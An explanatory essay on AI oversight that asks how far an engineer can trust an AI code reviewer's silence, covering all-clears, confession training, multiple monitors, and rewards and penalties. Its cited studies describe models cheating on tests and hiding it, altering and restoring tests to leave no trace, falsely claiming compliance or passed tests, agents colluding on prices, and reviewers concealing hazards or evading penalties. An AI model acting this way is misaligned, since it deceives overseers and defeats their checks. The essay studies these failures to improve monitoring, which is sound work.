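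The reason for a low reporting rate also affects how far the overseer can rely on her measurements. If the AI reviewer keeps quiet out of habit, the rate she measures with realistic planted hazards should hold in real work until the supplier changes the model. But a reviewer that conceals hazards may report only the ones it recognises as planted.

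## Arrangements that make silence informative, and their costs

The engineer can use planted hazards to find out how much she can infer from her reviewer's silence. If she can infer little, she can try to make the silence more informative by requiring an answer on every change, adding reviewers, or altering what the reviewer gains and loses by keeping quiet. All of these have drawbacks, and in some situations attackers can learn from the silence too.

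### Asking for an all-clear

The engineer can require the reviewer either to report a hazard or to post an all-clear with a record of the search. An empty comment box then means an answer is missing, and she can hold the change back until she gets one.

Asking a model for a report can reveal much that it did not mention while working. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing code to fit the faulty test. While they worked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text. The models admitted all 55 cheats when Ghosh then asked for a final report on what they had changed and anything the user should know.

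Other models disclose less. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 reports, and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, but they had only 10 and 5 such reports, respectively. Models that broke more rules also tended to disclose violations less often, so an all-clear may be least reliable from the agents that break the most rules.

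How the question is asked matters as well. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which an agent's second, broader search never returned any results. Each log ended with a question that only this search could answer. The model had to answer it and fill in a form with a section for anything unresolved. For 71 of the logs, it declared that nothing was unresolved, and for 70 when Rocchia repeated the test. For matched logs in which the search had returned results, it declared this 99 or 100 times. An overseer who had put the chance of missing results at 10% should lower her estimate only to about 7% after this all-clear.

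Yet when Rocchia asked directly whether any search had left data missing, the same model said yes for all 110 logs in the check. Rocchia reports no such check on the logs with complete results, so a model that always said yes would have scored as well. The model never recorded the gap in the form if it had left it out of the written answer, so the form added nothing. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the request, with no form, cut the number of answers that ignored the gap from 73 to 9, although most of the other answers still relied on the incomplete data and only added a caveat.

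So the engineer should ask specific questions, such as which files the reviewer didn't open and which tests didn't finish. But she can only ask about failures she has already thought of.

The overseer also needs evidence for the answers. Rocchia recommends checking any claim that everything is resolved against something observable, such as a search in the log that has no result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that reports state what each check established and list pending checks separately. In one of its cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. An accurate report would have described the test without claiming that the plugin would start normally. Nobody has yet tested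 whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the search record. Ghosh kept a signed log of the agent's every action and stored it where the agent couldn't reach it. In three runs, the log showed that Sonnet had changed the faulty test, run it, and changed it back, which left no trace in the final files. In five of a separate set of 40 runs, Sonnet wrote a report claiming that the tests passed when it hadn't yet run them, and corrected the report after they failed.

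Someone or something still has to interpret the log, though. Fixed rules applied to Ghosh's log caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, while a language model that read the log caught all of them. The engineer will probably also need a model to read the search records, because she has time to read only a tenth of the code, and reading the records herself won't save time if they are as long as the changes.

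### Training models to confess

A company can also train a model to answer honestly when asked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession, a second output that the model produces on request after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that applied, says whether it followed each one, and reports any difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the score for the main answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

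OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, but the engineer would want the share of violations that went unconfessed. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

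In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its main answers but became more honest in its confessions, eventually admitting nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that will convince a grader.

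That explanation is less reassuring for an AI that is supposed to raise warnings. A false "I found nothing" takes no effort to write, and a grader can expose it only by finding the hazard. The confession tests also didn't pressure the model to lie in its confession. OpenAI's researchers later looked at confessions from before the training and found no deliberate omissions there either, so the training may have made the model more thorough rather than more honest.

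A small independent replication used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on a task that required sentences with set numbers of words. Its confessions also became more honest with training, and they stayed honest when the prompt warned that failed answers would count against the model. But when the prompt ordered the model always to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures. Telling models without confession training to count every word before confessing removed most of their wrong confessions, which suggests those models simply hadn't checked.

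Other studies start with models that lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used five settings in which Claude models gave dishonest answers, in three of them because the researchers had trained them to. General honesty training on unrelated data raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026), interrogating models trained in self-reporting revealed whether they had hidden objectives, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Without the training, the models lied and the score was 0.

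Training can also make models confess less often, as it did in *AuditBench* (2026), where researchers gave models hidden behaviours and then trained them not to confess. Some models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* asked models about four traits, such as inventing citations, that they had not been trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, against at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If one reviewer in ten has such a trait and always admits it, and the others falsely confess as often as Llama did, nearly two in three confessions will be false.

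Further training may also make a model's reporting less honest. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on the same arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The researchers more than halved this spread by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, though this somewhat reduced its ability. The effect was smaller or absent in some other model families. Even so, if the supplier updates the reviewer, the engineer should measure its reporting rate again, even if its other test scores haven't changed.

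### Using several reporters

A second reviewer might speak up when the first keeps quiet. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who hears from several informed parties with opposed aims. She doesn't need to be good at interpreting silence, because whenever she is about to make the wrong decision, someone who would gain from the right one has a reason to show her the evidence.

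The online shop could set this up by rewarding one AI for releases and another for proven hazards, but it would work only while the two remained rivals, which isn't guaranteed. Huang and colleagues found that AI agents acting as competing sellers could drift into high prices without any explicit channel to agree on them, and that telling the agents not to collude often didn't prevent it.

More reviewers can help even if they all have the same aim, as long as they don't all miss the same hazards. Suppose three monitors each report half of all hazards and raise no false alarms. If they fail independently, all three miss a hazard with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are copies that always fail together, they miss 50%, the same as one monitor. The middle row of the table assumes the monitors share a blind spot covering a fifth of all hazards and fail independently on the rest.

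| How the three monitors fail | Hazards that none of them reports | Risk after silence from all three, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| With a shared blind spot | 24% | 2.6% |
| Always together | 50% | 5.3% |

With the shared blind spot, the risk is above 2%, so the engineer should still read the change herself. Even a hundred more monitors of the same kind would not reduce the missed share below 20%.

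Different models seem to share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agreed when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. Upgrading all the reviewers to the best available models could therefore make them less independent. These findings are a reason not to assume the 12.5%, although choosing the same wrong answer isn't quite the same as missing the same hole in the refund code.

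In the Colombian test, at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can discard a right answer that only a few models gave, but the engineer doesn't have to rely on a vote. If one reviewer posts a working attack and 14 post all-clears, she can run the attack.

Acting whenever any one monitor raises a warning is expensive if the engineer can't easily check warnings. Three independent monitors that each raise false alarms on 5% of harmless changes will together flag about 14% of them. Suppose one change in 200 is dangerous. Per 1,000 changes, three monitors would catch about 1.9 more hazards than one would, saving about $19,000 at $10,000 per hazard. They would also raise about 92 more false alarms, which would cost about $18,000 to review at $200 each. The extra monitors would barely be worth having, even if they cost nothing to run.

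The reviewers should also post their findings before they see one another's. Huang and colleagues found that groups of agents moved towards the majority view even when the moderator had initially opposed it. Agents also followed a colleague with apparent authority rather than a plan that met the required standards.

### Rewarding disclosure

A reviewer that wants a change to go live will stay silent about a hazard unless it gains more by reporting it. If a release is worth 1 to the reviewer, the company can make reporting the better choice by offering a reward above 1 for a proven hazard. Silence then becomes evidence that the change is safe. The company should reward only warnings that the engineer can verify, or it will end up rewarding false alarms. It also shouldn't reward the agent that wrote the code, which could plant hazards and then report them.

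During training, the reward is a higher score, which changes the model's behaviour without the model having to believe a promise. But the model has to make some reports for training to reward. Feng and colleagues found that direct rewards could increase or restore reporting while a model still sometimes reported, but not after reporting had disappeared from its responses. A reward might come too late for agents like those in Avalon-M1, whose reports to the test team had fallen to zero in 30 runs, unless researchers first gave them examples to learn from.

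Some AI safety researchers have proposed making offers to a finished model instead. The developer promises the model something it may value, such as money for a cause it favours, if it reveals a serious problem, which could be that its own aims differ from the intended ones. Such an offer might succeed with a model that had learned to conceal things in spite of its training, but only if the model believed the offer. If the model thinks the developer will pay with probability p, the reward must be worth more than 1/p times what the model gains from silence, or more than ten times as much when p is 10%.

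A model would have good reasons to doubt the offer. It can't take the company to court, and the company may have replaced it before the payment is due. Admitting that it has the wrong aims also gives the company a reason to train them away, and the model may care about little else.

The offer could also be a test. Researchers regularly tell models things that aren't true, often for good reasons. In one of Ghosh's experiments, the prompt described a "private" tool as unrecorded, but the log captured everything Sonnet did with it. If later models learn about such experiments from their training data, they may trust promises less. A company could try to earn trust by reserving one kind of promise that it always keeps and never uses in tests. Even then, a model that ignores the offer may have nothing to reveal, may not believe the company, or may want something the company can't give it.

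### Penalising silence

The company can also penalise the reviewer for concealing a hazard. If the reviewer gains 1 by keeping quiet and the company exposes the concealment 20% of the time, a penalty of P reduces the reviewer's average payoff from concealment by 0.2 × P. The penalty must therefore be at least 5 to offset the gain. If the company exposes concealment only 2% of the time, the penalty must be at least 50.

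*No News Is Good News* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies a similar threat, lawsuits against companies that hide bad news. When concealment is risky enough, managers disclose bad news, and investors can treat silence as a good sign. Managers then have less reason to publish good news, because their silence already implies it.

A penalty could have the same effect on a reviewer whose goal is for every change to go live. If the penalty makes the reviewer post an attack for every hazard it detects, and it detects 90% of them, silence lowers the engineer's estimate from 10% to 1.1% instead of leaving it unchanged.

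Some evidence suggests that models respond to the prospect of scrutiny. On 60 of Ghosh's impossible tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the ordinary instructions, eight times when they added that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, six times when they added only "This session is recorded," and once when they instead told it not to write code specially to pass the tests. None of these additions mentioned a penalty, and the most effective one didn't mention an observer, so the results don't show that the model feared exposure. They also concern cheating, not the reporting of hazards.

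Penalties for concealment work only if the company can prove what the reviewer knew. When a hole turns up in the refund code, anyone can confirm it, but only a log might show that the reviewer had noticed it. A reviewer could avoid the penalty by keeping sparse notes or by not looking.

The company must also still be able to impose the penalty when the hazard is discovered, which it can't do if the shop has gone bankrupt or replaced the model. The threat is weakest for the most serious hazards, such as a hole that lets AI agents approve their own changes. An agent that exploits the hole may be able to prevent the penalty too, in which case no multiple of the gain is large enough to deter it.

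The company could penalise the reviewer for every hazard it misses, which would avoid having to prove that the reviewer knew about the hazard. But if warnings carry no penalty, the reviewer can protect itself by warning about every change without opening a file, and the engineer would again have to read everything.

The company can prevent this by penalizing warnings as well. Suppose the reviewer's training score falls by the equivalent of $200 for each warning, which is the cost of the engineer's reading time, and by $10,000 for each missed hazard. If 100 of 1,000 payment changes are dangerous, warning about everything lowers the reviewer's score by $200,000. If it examines the changes properly, it warns about 90 dangerous ones and 45 harmless ones and misses ten hazards. Its score then falls by $127,000, so examining the changes is the better policy.

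That remains true only while the penalty for a miss is below about $17,300. If the company raises it to $100,000 after a bad incident, looking properly costs the reviewer over $1 million, while warning about everything still costs $200,000. The reviewer would then warn about every change, and the engineer would have no way to tell which warnings matter.

### Committing to silence when attackers are watching

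If both the engineer and attackers can see the AI's silence, the shop may be better off with an AI that never publishes anything about its security. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that an AI can harm the side it is trying to help just by being able to prove good news in public.

In their example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table gives each side's payoff, which depends on the attacker's choice and the defender's type.

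| Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff if strong | Defender's payoff if weak | Attacker's payoff if the defender is strong | Attacker's payoff if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

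We now add an AI that knows which type the defender is, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for the defender at that moment. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the AI says nothing. But the attacker knows that the AI would have spoken up for a strong defender, so it concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, and the defender gets −10. The defender's average payoff is half of 3 plus half of −10, or −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI.

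This is another case of unraveling, with the attacker in the place of the sceptical buyer. As with the safety scores, it depends on how often the AI has evidence to show. Suppose the AI can prove a strong defender's strength only some of the time, perhaps because its tests sometimes crash. The attacker prefers a major attack only if it thinks the probability that the defender is weak is above 75%, and silence raises its estimate that high only if the proof is available more than two-thirds of the time. The defender's average payoff is 2.3 when the proof is available 60% of the time, which is better than having no AI, but −3.95 at 70%, so a modest improvement in the AI's tests could seriously harm the defender.

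The defender can restore the payoff of 2 by committing in advance to an AI that reveals nothing. A promise alone isn't enough, because a defender that turns out to be strong could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by publishing the proof. Attackers will expect a strong defender to publish, so they will take silence as a sign of weakness. The online shop would have to make publication impossible, for example by giving its AI auditor no public channel, and attackers would have to know it had done so.

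Moving the reports to a private channel doesn't remove every danger, though it usually seems sensible. In another example by Mattsson and colleagues, the AI can speak privately to the defender. The attacker never sees the message but knows that the defender is getting good advice, so it changes its plan, and the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2.

The engineer should therefore keep required all-clears inside the company. If the shop's code and review comments were public, strangers could see which payment changes went live without an all-clear and start looking for flaws there.
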